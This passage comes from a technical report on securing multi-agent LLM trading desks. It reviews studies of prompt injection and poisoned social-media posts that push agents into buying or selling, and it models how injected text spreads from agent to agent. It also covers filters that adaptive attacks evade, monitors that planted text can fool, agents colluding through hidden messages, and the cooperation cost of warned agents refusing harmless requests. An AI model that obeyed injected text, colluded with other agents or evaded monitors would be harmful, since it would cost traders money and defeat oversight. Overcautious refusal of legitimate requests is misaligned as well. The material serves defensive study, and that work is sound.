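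No structure was reliably best for Qwen3. Its results for buying come from only 45 to 106 decisions per structure, because the model would have bought anyway on most days. Na and colleagues devised a score to predict each structure's resistance from its voting rule and the number of times it combines reports. The score matched the average order of the four structures but correlated only weakly with the individual results (0.18), so a diagram of a system's connections is a poor substitute for testing the system.

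Splitting the work among several agents helped on average. Across the three attacks aimed at buying, a single GPT-4.1 agent complied 70.2% of the time, while the four multi-agent structures complied 29.1% to 48.1% of the time. With Qwen3, the single agent complied 87.9% of the time and the four structures 60.1% to 82.2%.

### Changed decisions and lost money

A changed decision doesn't always cost money. Na and colleagues replayed the decisions with $100,000 in a single asset. Each buy invested all the cash, each sell closed the whole position, and short selling wasn't possible. They then changed one day's decision at a time and measured the difference in the final balance.

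| Compromised role | Decisions changed | Average effect per attempt | Median effect of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Social-media analyst | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| News analyst | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack on the risk manager nearly always changed the decision, but a successful attack typically had no effect on the balance. A buy order does nothing if the account is already fully invested, and a sell order does nothing if the account holds no shares. A successful attack on the trader typically lost $85, but large gains on a few days made the attack profitable on average.

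Attacks that continued through the whole period did more damage. Without an attack, the voting version of GPT-4.1 beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.27 percentage points. Forged news that encouraged buying cut this lead to 0.27 points, and hidden instructions left the voting version 0.11 points behind. The version with a single decision-maker had a smaller lead without an attack, 5.37 points, but kept 1.37 points of it under forged news and 3.92 under hidden instructions.

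The voting system probably led because it stayed in cash while prices fell. After the attack made it buy, it rarely voted to sell, so its return was almost the same as from buying and holding.

These amounts are a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could take. The replay left out trading costs and price impact, all five assets are heavily traded, and the account couldn't borrow. A real attacker could wait for a day when the account holds a large position, or choose a thinly traded stock. The attack success rate is useful for comparing defences, but a desk also needs to record the loss and the largest position that each attack produces.

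### Rising shares of poisoned posts

Sua and colleagues studied an attacker who can only publish social-media posts. Their basic system has three analysts, who cover social media, news and company accounts. A coordinator agent combines their reports, and a risk controller and an executor turn the result into trades. The attacker's posts made up 15% to 75% of the posts the social-media analyst read. The experiment assumes that the attacker's posts get past any filter and measures the damage they then do.

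Posts that were always negative made the analyst's forecasts steadily more pessimistic. On the study's scale, the average forecast fell by 0.78 when 15% of the posts were poisoned and by 1.41 at 75%. The coordinator's forecast fell about half as much, by 0.41 and 0.59, because the coordinator also read the other two analysts' reports.

Sua and colleagues compared this system with a single agent that read everything itself, and with three systems that had more coordinators. The first used two coordinators that exchanged views. The second had one coordinator look only for reasons to buy and another only for reasons to sell. In the third, three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources, and another agent discounted any outlier. The table gives the change in the month's return, in percentage points, compared with the same system without an attack.

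| System | GPT-4o mini, 15% poisoned | 45% | 75% | Qwen2.5-7B, 15% poisoned | 45% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 | −4.5 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| One coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 | −1.5 | −4.7 | −6.1 |
| Two coordinators | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Buy and sell coordinators | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Paired sources | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

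The single agent lost about five percentage points with only 15% of the posts poisoned. Adding one coordinator helped a great deal at that level but much less as the share of poisoned posts rose. With Qwen2.5-7B and 75% of posts poisoned, the system with one coordinator did worse than the single agent, an exception to Sua and colleagues' general conclusion that a single agent is the most fragile design. The systems with more coordinators did better at the higher shares with both models.

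The evidence is thin, because every test used one stock, Apple, during one month, November 2021. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Posts with random opinions also changed the monthly return by up to 2.4 points, so the differences among the three best systems may be due to chance. The result may also depend on the market, since negative posts could help an agent that trades a falling stock. Sua and colleagues say that a longer test in different markets might give different results.

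### How many agents should read a message

Some attacks spread from agent to agent. In one, called Prompt Infection, planted text makes each agent repeat it in its own messages. In another, an image placed in one agent's memory spread through conversations to almost all the agents in simulations of up to a million.

The danger depends on how many agents read each message. Suppose that *k* agents read it, and that each has a probability *p* of obeying the planted text and passing it on. One compromised agent then infects, on average:

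*R = k × p*

If *R* is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last on average, and the attack dies out; above 1, it can grow into an outbreak. Wang and Saxena take *p* from the prompt-injection tests by Zhao and colleagues, where attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An outbreak needs at least ten readers at 10.7% (*R* = 1.07, compared with 0.96 for nine) and at least four at 29.6% (*R* = 1.18, compared with 0.89 for three).

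Even when *R* is above 1, the attack may fail by chance in its first few steps. The probability *q* that it dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of:

*q = (1 − p + pq)^k*

The attack ends only if each of the *k* readers either escapes infection, with probability 1 − *p*, or becomes infected and starts a branch that later dies out, with probability *pq*. When *p* is 10.7%, the chance of a lasting outbreak is 14% with ten readers and 85% with twenty. When *p* is 29.6%, the chance is 97% with ten readers.

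The calculation assumes that readers respond independently and that every message reaches agents that haven't seen the attack. Agents built on the same model are likely to respond alike. In the extreme case, a message infects all ten readers or none. With a 10.7% success rate, the average number of infections is still 1.07, but the chance of infecting anyone falls from 68% to 10.7%.

The value of *p* is even less certain, because the 10.7% averages over very different channels. The threshold is two readers for group chat, where every attack worked, and 52 for the other channels combined.

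Other tests also give very different rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested models with different agent software, while *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition. The competition's rates are lower because it counted every chat a participant started, including those that never led to a submitted attack.

| Test | Model | Attack success rate | Readers needed for an outbreak |
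|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% to 12.5% | 9 to 11 |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | GPT-5.4 | 58.1% to 59.1% | 2 |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | about 200 |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |

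These rates measure how often agents carried out the attacker's goal, but an outbreak also requires them to pass the text on. Wang and Saxena therefore treat the rates they use as upper limits for *p*, so the real thresholds may be higher.

The main concern on a small desk is that even one infected trader agent can place bad orders. A lasting outbreak is not the concern, because the desk soon runs out of agents to infect. If five trader agents read the same report and each is independently infected with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. That is 43% when *p* is 10.7% and 83% when *p* is 29.6%. With two readers, the chances fall to 20% and 50%. The policy engine can reduce the number of readers by sending each report only to the agents that trade the stock it covers.

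False facts can spread more easily than hidden instructions. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false statement in groups of cooperating agents and fitted a model to its spread. The estimated probability that an agent adopted the statement from another agent's output ranged from 37% to 92% per round, depending on how the agents were connected. In each round, at most 2.5% of the agents that had adopted it dropped it. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents relied on it. The tasks did not involve trading, but a desk should not expect later agents to correct a false report from an earlier one.

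### Tests of message filters

Xie and colleagues also built a filter that sits between agents. It records which earlier message each claim came from and intervenes when an error begins to spread. The filter kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs and required no change to how the agents were connected.

Other filters scan for hidden instructions. Wang and Saxena cite one that detected every self-copying message in its developers' own test and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, a desk that sends 200 harmless messages a day would get about three false alarms. They also cite a method that detects attacks from the pattern of connections between agents. It recovered just over 40% of the performance lost to prompt injection.

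These results may not hold against an attacker who knows about the filter. According to Wang and Saxena, attacks adapted to their targets got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. A desk can use a filter to reduce how many attacks reach its agents, but a good test result doesn't justify loosening the order caps.

*SAIGuard* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a message would affect each agent and the group, then cleans or rewrites the message if it looks dangerous. The sender stays connected, so the other agents don't lose its useful information. On a trading desk, rewriting is risky because a language model could change a number or drop a qualification. It is safer to withhold the message, save the original for the operator, and ask the sender for a new report based on another source.

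### The cost to cooperation

Agents that distrust messages may also refuse legitimate requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues measured this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents (*Multi-Agent Security Tax*, 2025). One agent received a harmful instruction, and the attack succeeded if the group caused an explosion. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how many the agents followed.

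The study compared two kinds of defence. Some agents had instructions that warned them about suspicious messages, and others had a false memory of handling such a message safely. Each defence had one version that taught the agent only to refuse and another that also taught it to act against the attack.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
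| Warning, refuse | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning, refuse and act | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory, refuse | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory, refuse and act | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings made the agents safer but much less cooperative. For one version of GPT-4o, they prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with one warning and 16.7% with the other. The false memories did not measurably reduce cooperation on average, so the "tax" in the title applies mainly to the warnings. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on both safety and cooperation when it received a warning.

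This early result comes from models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation and covers only 12 harmful instructions and one kind of attack. Whether agents accept odd requests is also a rough measure of cooperation. The best defence in the table would be awkward to use at the example desk, because the desk tries to keep false records out of its agents' memory.

A policy engine blocks messages according to their sender and fields, so it doesn't make the agents more suspicious, but it can still block a legitimate message that doesn't fit the expected format or range. After a two-for-one stock split, for example, each share is worth half as much, and a correct price report may look like an error or an attack. A desk that tests its message rules with forged reports should also send genuine but unusual messages, such as notices of stock splits, notices of suspended shares and urgent requests to close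 a position, and count how many get through.

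## Monitoring agents for abnormal behaviour

Order caps and message rules apply to one order or one message at a time. An agent can satisfy all of them and still act strangely, for example by switching to unfamiliar companies and cancelling half its orders. A monitor records what each agent does, compares this with that agent's usual behaviour, and raises an alarm when the difference is large.

### What to record

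The policy engine at the example desk already handles every order and message, so it can keep the record without relying on what the agents report about themselves.

| Signal | What the monitor calculates | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Order rate | Orders per hour, including blocked ones | News about several holdings |
| Cancellations | Share of orders withdrawn before they trade | Market making |
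| Asset class | Orders outside the agent's permitted list | A new assignment that nobody recorded |
| Size against liquidity | Order size relative to the shares on offer near the current price | A brief shortage of offers |
| Loss | Change in the combined value of cash and holdings | A falling market |
| Messages | Number, type, receivers and cited sources | A busy news day |
| Agreement | Share of agents trading one stock in the same direction | A real event that all of them read about |

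*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measures liquidity as the typical quantity other participants quote at the best bid and ask. It excludes the agent's own orders, which would otherwise make a large order look small relative to the market.

The record needs to include blocked orders because a cap can prevent an alarm from going off. Nandi and colleagues prove that if a cap keeps an agent's waiting orders below twice the typical quantity, an alarm set at three times the typical quantity can never go off. A month without alarms is then no evidence that the agent is behaving normally, but a count of blocked orders would still reveal an agent that keeps trying to exceed the cap.

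Some alarms point to a fault in an agent that is doing an honest task. Nandi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 an honest market-making task in a simulated market. In 10 of 30 sessions without order checks, the agent set off an alarm by trading with itself, because a new order matched one of its own waiting orders. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30 sessions. Order checks eliminated the self-trades, but the full set of checks also cut the agent's completed trades by about 15%.

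### A baseline for each agent

A baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour, such as the average and spread of each signal at each time of day. Each agent needs its own baseline. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector on simulated sessions and set one threshold for all traders, so that at most 5% of the legitimate training sessions raised false alarms. On new data, the detector flagged 15 of 500 legitimate sessions (3%), but all 15 belonged to one large market maker, which had false alarms in 15% of its sessions.

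A new agent has no history, so its first baseline has to come from its written assignment and from similar agents. Many of the firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) already keep an inventory of what each algorithm should do, who owns it and where it trades.

Comparing an agent with its peers helps to show whether a change in its behaviour comes from the agent or the market. If an agent goes from 20 to 30 orders an hour while nine similar agents each go from 20 to 29, the market is the likely cause. If the nine stay at 20, the operator should look at that agent's inputs and instructions.

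A baseline records an agent's usual behaviour, which may include forbidden conduct. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trading program whose only objective was to maximise profit learned to spoof, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to trade on them. If an agent had spoofed since its first day, its baseline would treat spoofing as normal. The monitor therefore also needs fixed rules against forbidden conduct.

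### How many alarms are false

Suppose a broker monitors 1,000 agents, one of which is compromised, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the sound agents each day. The expected number of false alarms is:

*999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 a day*

If the monitor also flags the compromised agent, there are about ten false alarms for each true one, so a flagged agent has about a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of being compromised.

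The real ratio is probably worse. A monitor that catches the compromised agent 80% of the time produces 12.5 false alarms for each true one. If the broker has a compromised agent on one of 20 trading days, it gets about 200 false alarms and at most one true alarm.

Adding signals also adds false alarms. If each of the seven signals in the table has a 1% false alarm rate and they vary independently, the monitor wrongly flags 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, of sound agents. That is 68 a day, or 34 hours of work if a person spends half an hour on each.

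The number of agents matters just as much. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per agent per trading day, the five trader agents at the example desk would cause one false alarm every 20 trading days, which one operator can easily investigate. A broker with 150,000 agent accounts, roughly the number Robinhood reported in September 2026, would get 1,500 a day.

Requiring two signals to be abnormal before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If each signal has a 1% daily false alarm rate and the two are independent, both will be abnormal for 0.01% of sound agents each day, or one false alarm every ten days among 1,000 agents. In practice, false alarms would be more common because a volatile day raises order rates, cancellations and losses together. The monitor would also miss a compromise that affects only one signal.

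### A rise from 20 to 30 orders an hour

The choice of test affects how quickly an alarm goes off. If an agent normally averages 20 orders an hour and its orders arrive independently, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 4.5. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off at 34 orders in one hour.

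A cumulative-sum test adds up smaller excesses. If *x* is the number of orders in the latest hour, the monitor updates a running total *S*:

*new S = max(0, old S + x − 25)*

The reference value of 25 is halfway between the normal rate of 20 orders an hour and the rate of 30 that the monitor should detect. The total, *S*, tends to fall back to zero at the normal rate but grows by about five an hour at the higher rate. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds 10.

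Suppose the agent sends 27, 31 and 29 orders in three successive hours. The total rises to 2, then 8, then 12, and the alarm goes off in the third hour. The three-standard-deviation test does not trigger because no single hour reaches 34.

The Poisson distribution gives these long-run results for the two tests:

| Test | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate rises to 30 | Chance of no alarm within six hours |
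|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | About 370 hours | 3.9 hours | 17% |
| Cumulative sum | About 490 hours | 2.9 hours | 3% |

The cumulative sum is about an hour faster and gives fewer false alarms. Its advantage disappears when the change is large. If the agent suddenly sent 100 orders in an hour, both tests would catch it at the first hourly check, and a cap on the order rate would already have stopped it.

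In a 6.5-hour trading day, the two tests wrongly flag about 1.7% and 1.3% of sound agents. Either test alone would exceed a 1% daily allowance for false alarms.

Real orders also cluster around the market's opening and major news, so the hourly count varies more than it would under a Poisson distribution. If the count's true standard deviation is 8, the first test needs a threshold of 44, and an hour with 30 orders is unremarkable. The operator should therefore set both thresholds from the agent's own records.

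### Several agents acting together

Comparing each agent only with its own baseline can miss coordination between agents. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warns that agents can mount attacks in which each agent's part looks harmless, and that they may hide messages to one another in ordinary text. *SentinelAgent* (2025) proposes monitoring a multi-agent system as a graph, checking each agent, each link between two agents, and longer paths through several agents. Collusion is one of the threats it covers.

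The monitor can count how many agents make the same trade at the same time. Suppose each of ten agents sells a particular stock in 10% of hours. If they decided independently, five or more would sell in the same hour about once in 610 hours. But agents that share models and news don't decide independently, so the firm has to measure their normal level of agreement and set the alarm above it.

To find the cause of a group alarm, the operator can start with the policy engine's record of where each report came from. If all the sellers relied on one report, the next step is to check whether it is true. If they all acted on a message from the same agent, that agent may be compromised or faulty. Trades that fit together without a shared report or message could indicate collusion, although agents built on the same model may also respond to a price in the same way.

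In each case, the first response can be to lower the cap on the agents' combined orders in that stock. Isolating a single agent would help only if it had misled the others. Only a broker or an exchange can run this check across agents with different owners.

### What detection experiments have found

Most recent experiments on detecting abnormal agents used tasks unrelated to trading. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) studied seven applications, including a trip planner and an estate agency. For each, a program was trained on more than 2,000 normal runs to compress and reconstruct the record of a run. The system raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, which means the run is unlike those the program learned from.

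*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) tested monitors on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all machine-written and set in a travel-planning system. It compared a language model with four simple text patterns, then tested a behavioural check on 100 longer conversations.

Nandi and colleagues used trading orders, but only simulated ones. Their manipulative sessions came from 24 order schedules, each run on 100 market paths.

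| Study | Detector | Bad cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nandi and colleagues | Trained on labelled sessions | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 500 |
| Nandi and colleagues | Orders and cancellations per completed trade | 1,816 of 2,400 | 23 of 500 |
| Solomon and colleagues | Trained on normal runs | 76.8% | 26.7% |
| Gosmar and Dahl | Language model (Gemma 4 12B) | 419 of 500 | 57 of 500 |
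| Gosmar and Dahl | Four text patterns | 130 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Gosmar and Dahl | Behavioural check on conversations | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The perfect result in the first row needs the most caution because the detector was trained on other schedules of the same general type. It may do worse against a different kind of manipulation. Nandi and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy in real markets.

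LumiMAS's accuracy varied widely between attacks, which its averages don't show. It caught 94% of runs in which a malicious web page sent the agent into a loop, with 6% false alarms. This kind of attack changes the length and shape of a run. With poisoned memory, LumiMAS caught 61% of the bad runs but also flagged 65% of the normal ones, which is no better than guessing. A version that used only the meaning of the agents' text did better, catching 71% with 28% false alarms. The results on poisoned memory are discouraging for a trading desk, because this attack can change which stock an agent buys without changing how it goes about the task.

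The behavioural check in the last row flagged every conversation where someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Trading agents also repeat themselves, for example when they check a price every few minutes.

Thresholds can matter as much as the choice of model. Gosmar and Dahl adjusted the thresholds for a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on half of the messages and tested it on the other half. It caught 69% of attacks in the test half, up from 40% with its original settings, while false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Combining Gemma with the text patterns, so that either could raise an alarm, caught no additional attacks and increased false alarms from 57 to 84.

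*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) studies honest mistakes instead of attacks. It tests 25 detection methods on 17,180 labelled actions by groups of agents solving escape-room puzzles. About a fifth of the actions were wrong. The main score is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong action as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Without labelled examples, language models were the most useful detectors, scoring 0.54 to 0.60. The best method trained only on correct actions scored 0.70. The best score was 0.80 with 5% of the wrong actions labelled and 0.88 with full labels. A trading desk rarely has a collection of known attacks on its own agents, so it should expect scores near the lower end of this range unless it stages attacks and labels them itself.

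Ma and colleagues also found that the first error in a chain was usually harder to detect than an isolated error, while errors in the middle of a chain were easier to detect. At the example desk, a monitor might therefore flag the trader agent when the original mistake was in the news agent's report.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a different approach, which looks for signs of malicious agents in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The tests, again outside trading, covered systems with up to 40% of their agents compromised. A desk that uses a model through its supplier's online service usually can't see these numbers.

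### From an alarm to a response

An alarm is useful only if the desk has decided in advance what will follow. The example desk could use three levels of response, with invented settings:

| Response | Trigger | What happens | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | One signal outside its baseline | The agent keeps trading while the operator reviews its latest orders and sources | The operator, with a written reason |
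| Lower the caps | Two signals at once, or an alarm about several agents | The policy engine halves the caps on order size and rate but still allows sales of existing holdings | The operator, after checking the cause |
| Isolate | An order in a forbidden asset class, or use of the agent's key from an unknown machine | The policy engine blocks the agent's orders and messages and saves its memory for investigation | The operator and a second person |

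The triggers for isolation are events that should never happen in normal operation, so they cause few false alarms. Statistical signals lead to milder responses because they are often wrong.

A simple calculation can help to choose the response. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged agent is compromised, *L* the loss that isolation would prevent, and *C* the cost of isolating a sound agent by mistake. Isolation is worthwhile when:

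*p > C ÷ (C + L)*

In the example with 1,000 agents, *p* was about 9%. If isolation would prevent a loss of $6,000 and a mistake costs $200, the threshold is 3%, so the broker should isolate the agent. If a mistake costs $1,000, perhaps because the agent can't sell a falling stock, the threshold is 14%, and lowering the caps is the better choice.

The response to an alert should not depend heavily on how the monitor classifies the attack. Gemma detected 44 of the 50 attacks that misused an identity, but put only 8 of the 50 in the right category. A system that revoked credentials only when the monitor reported an identity attack would have left them active in the other 42.

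### Duties under RTS 6 and the FCA's findings

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires investment firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading whenever they are sending orders. The monitoring must cover clients' orders under the firm's trading code and, if the firm trades in several markets or asset classes, trading across them. The trader in charge of an algorithm must take part, so a firm can't leave the monitoring entirely to software.

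Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must have a process for acting on them as soon as possible, which may include an orderly withdrawal from the market. It must also test its contact procedures so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. The rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, set the same limit for alerts from the venues' own real-time monitoring.

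A desk can meet the deadline more easily if ordinary software raises the first alert and a language model examines it afterwards. On a laptop, Gemma took an average of 9.5 seconds to judge one message, while the text patterns took less than a thousandth of a second. The LumiMAS detector needed about 0.06 seconds. Faster hardware would speed up the language model.

RTS 6 treats surveillance for market manipulation as a separate task. Article 13 requires an automated system that covers all orders and transactions, but allows its alerts to come as late as the next trading day. A firm needs both kinds of monitoring, because an agent can manipulate prices without causing visible disorder, and disorder can also come from a fault in the agent.

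The FCA's review covered ten firms that trade with their own money, and it did not deal specifically with language-model agents. Many of the firms had built their own surveillance systems, and all of them gave attention to calibrating their alerts. Some also rechecked random samples of closed alerts, which is one of the few ways to discover that staff have been dismissing true alarms.

At other firms, the FCA found surveillance that had not kept up with the trading. Some had no formal procedure for investigating alerts, which often slowed investigations. In some cases, a few employees were responsible for a large number of alerts. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator used attestations, which are formal statements from a firm, to make sure that two firms improved.

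These problems arose at professional firms with compliance departments. Someone running a trading agent at home is unlikely to do better, so brokers have a reason to monitor agent accounts themselves.

### Noise, changing markets and poisoned monitors

One objection is that losses from an attack look like ordinary bad luck. Suppose an agent manages $200,000 and its daily result has a standard deviation of 1%, or $2,000. If a compromise costs it 0.2% a day, the average loss reaches three standard errors only after:

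*(3 × 1 ÷ 0.2)² = 225 trading days*

By then the agent has lost about $90,000. Comparing it with similar agents shortens the wait. If four fifths of the variance comes from market movements that affect all of them, removing these movements leaves a standard deviation of about 0.45% and cuts the wait to 45 days, which is still far too long.

Losses should be a backup signal, because some attacks cause no losses at first, and one in TradeTrap even made money. Checking the agent's prices and positions against the broker's records doesn't depend on profit, and a mismatch is visible on the first day.

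Normal behaviour changes with the market, so a baseline from a calm month will produce many false alarms in a volatile one. Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining the monitor periodically. They found that retraining was necessary after an agent's tools were replaced, but usually not after small changes to its task. Training took little more than an hour on an ordinary processor.

Choosing data for the baseline is hard because a monitor trained on a month when an agent was already compromised will treat the compromise as normal. The operator should leave out days with unexplained alarms and keep the old baseline running beside the new one for a while. Neither step helps much in a crisis, when every agent's behaviour changes at once and comparisons with peers lose their value. The desk then has to rely on its caps and on freezes triggered by price.

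Using a language model as a monitor raises a more serious objection, because the monitor may read the same poisoned text as the agent it watches. Choosing a model from another supplier offers only limited protection, since the two models may still make the same mistakes.

Most of the signals in this section are counts and prices, which ordinary software can check without reading any text. If the desk uses a language model, for example to judge whether a message contains an attack, it should allow the model to raise an alarm or lower a cap, but never to close an alarm or restore a cap.

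In LumiMAS, a language model reviewed the alarms and dismissed those it classified as harmless, which reduced the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average. This would help a broker with hundreds of alarms a day. But the model often misclassified attacks as ordinary errors, and text planted in the record could cause it to dismiss a true alarm. It is safer to let the model rank the alarms but not dismiss any, although a person must then read more false alarms.

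## Halting an agent and restarting it

Once a monitor raises a serious alarm, the desk has to stop the agent's orders. An automatic halt does this by a fixed rule, without calling a language model. A hard stop, also called a kill switch, leaves the decision to a person.

A trading desk needs both an automatic rule and a person who can halt the agent. The rule can react in a fraction of a second, but only to events its author foresaw. The person may need minutes to decide, but can act on a phone call from a supplier who has just been hacked, before any order looks strange.

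### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of a late halt is Knight Capital's on 1 August 2012, which involved no attacker or language model. Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

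Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. In late July 2012 a technician copied new software to the router's servers but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

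When flagged orders reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it could no longer tell when to stop. From 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders and completed over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. (The figure of 4 million is sometimes given as the number of orders, but it counts trades.)

Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

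Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The old code was still on those servers, so flagged orders started Power Peg there too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million:

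*$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute*

This figure is an average, and the loss became final only when Knight closed the positions. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic halt tied to the account's $2 million limit would have triggered within about a second.

In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading volume while the price moved by over 10%. Some other participants traded at worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some at better ones. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

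### Four minutes to reach a decision

Wang and Saxena timed five complete runs of TradingAgents, and the median time to reach one decision was more than 240 seconds. They used the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning, so a normal installation is probably slower. At Knight's average rate of loss, four minutes would have cost about $41 million.

An agent can take longer than one decision to react to a price change. Suppose each decision takes 240 seconds, and the agent reads prices only when it begins a decision and starts the next as soon as it finishes the last. If the price collapses during a decision, the agent finishes that decision on old prices, which takes another 120 seconds on average. It then needs 240 seconds for the next decision, so an average of six minutes passes before any order reflects the collapse.

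How fast a halt must be depends on the trading strategy. Wang and Saxena put the necessary reaction time at about ten seconds for daily trading and less than a ten-thousandth of a second for high-frequency trading. TradingAgents misses even the ten-second target because its risk managers can override a dangerous trade only by discussing it. Twelve of the 15 designs in the review describe no rapid reaction, and none of the 15 describes a halt that works without the model.

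Wang and Saxena recommend a separate "fast path" of ordinary software that checks for a price move of more than three standard deviations within a minute, a sudden widening of the gap between the best bid and ask, or a jump in volatility. When it detects one of these, it blocks new orders and cancels non-essential pending ones without starting another round of reasoning.

The rule for ending a halt should be stricter than the rule for starting it. If trading stopped when market moves reached three standard deviations and resumed at 2.9, a volatile market could switch the agent on and off every few seconds. The desk might instead require moves to stay below one standard deviation for ten minutes before trading resumes. This suits a halt caused by the market, but if the agent may be the cause, a person should decide when it resumes.

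### Blocking the route to the market

The halt has to work at the points that every order must pass, because an operator can't rely on the agent to obey a message to stop trading. A compromised agent may have been told to ignore such messages, a faulty one may be stuck in a loop, and a thief with the broker key can place orders without the agent.

The example desk has two such points. The policy engine is its order gateway, the last program on the desk's side before the broker, and can block an order immediately. The broker can cancel the key, which also stops orders that bypass the policy engine. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, applies the same idea to the whole economy. It suggests that withdrawing an AI system's access to payment networks could serve as a kill switch, because the system can't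 do much without money.

An agent's orders stay in the order book after its computer is switched off, so they must be cancelled separately. Some exchanges cancel a participant's waiting orders when the connection drops. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade association FIA, cautions that this typically doesn't work for customers who trade through a broker's systems. The exchange can detect only a drop in the broker's connection, so the customer has to ask the broker to cancel the orders.

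### The halt procedure

The desk needs several levels of halt, so that it can stop one agent without stopping everything. The settings below are invented.

| Level | What stops | Automatic trigger | People who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent's sub-account | The agent reaches its $6,000 daily loss cap | Operator or deputy |
| Strategy | All agents that trade one stock or use one source | Three of the five agents sell the same stock within ten minutes because of one report | Operator or deputy |
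| Firm | All five sub-accounts | Combined losses reach $20,000 in a day | Operator or deputy |
| Broker | The whole account, including orders sent with stolen keys | The broker's own limits | Broker's staff, with or without a request from the desk |

The first level is for a single compromised or faulty agent, and the second is for several sound agents reacting to the same report. When the cause is unknown, it is safer to stop the whole firm and then release the agents that turn out to be unaffected.

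Commercial trading software can already cancel orders selectively. *Emergency Controls*, documentation from the trading-software supplier CQG, describes a screen that can cancel orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can cancel only buys or only sells.

At any level, the order of the steps matters:

1. **Block new orders.** The policy engine rejects everything from the halted agents. If it cancelled old orders first, the agents could replace them just as quickly.
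2. **Cancel resting orders.** These are orders waiting in the book. The desk uses a separate key that can view and cancel orders but can't place any, so that it still works after the trading key is gone.
3. **Revoke the trading key.** The broker cancels the policy engine's key for the affected sub-accounts, in case someone has copied it.
4. **Leave open positions alone.** Shares that the agents already own stay where they are until a person decides what to do with them.
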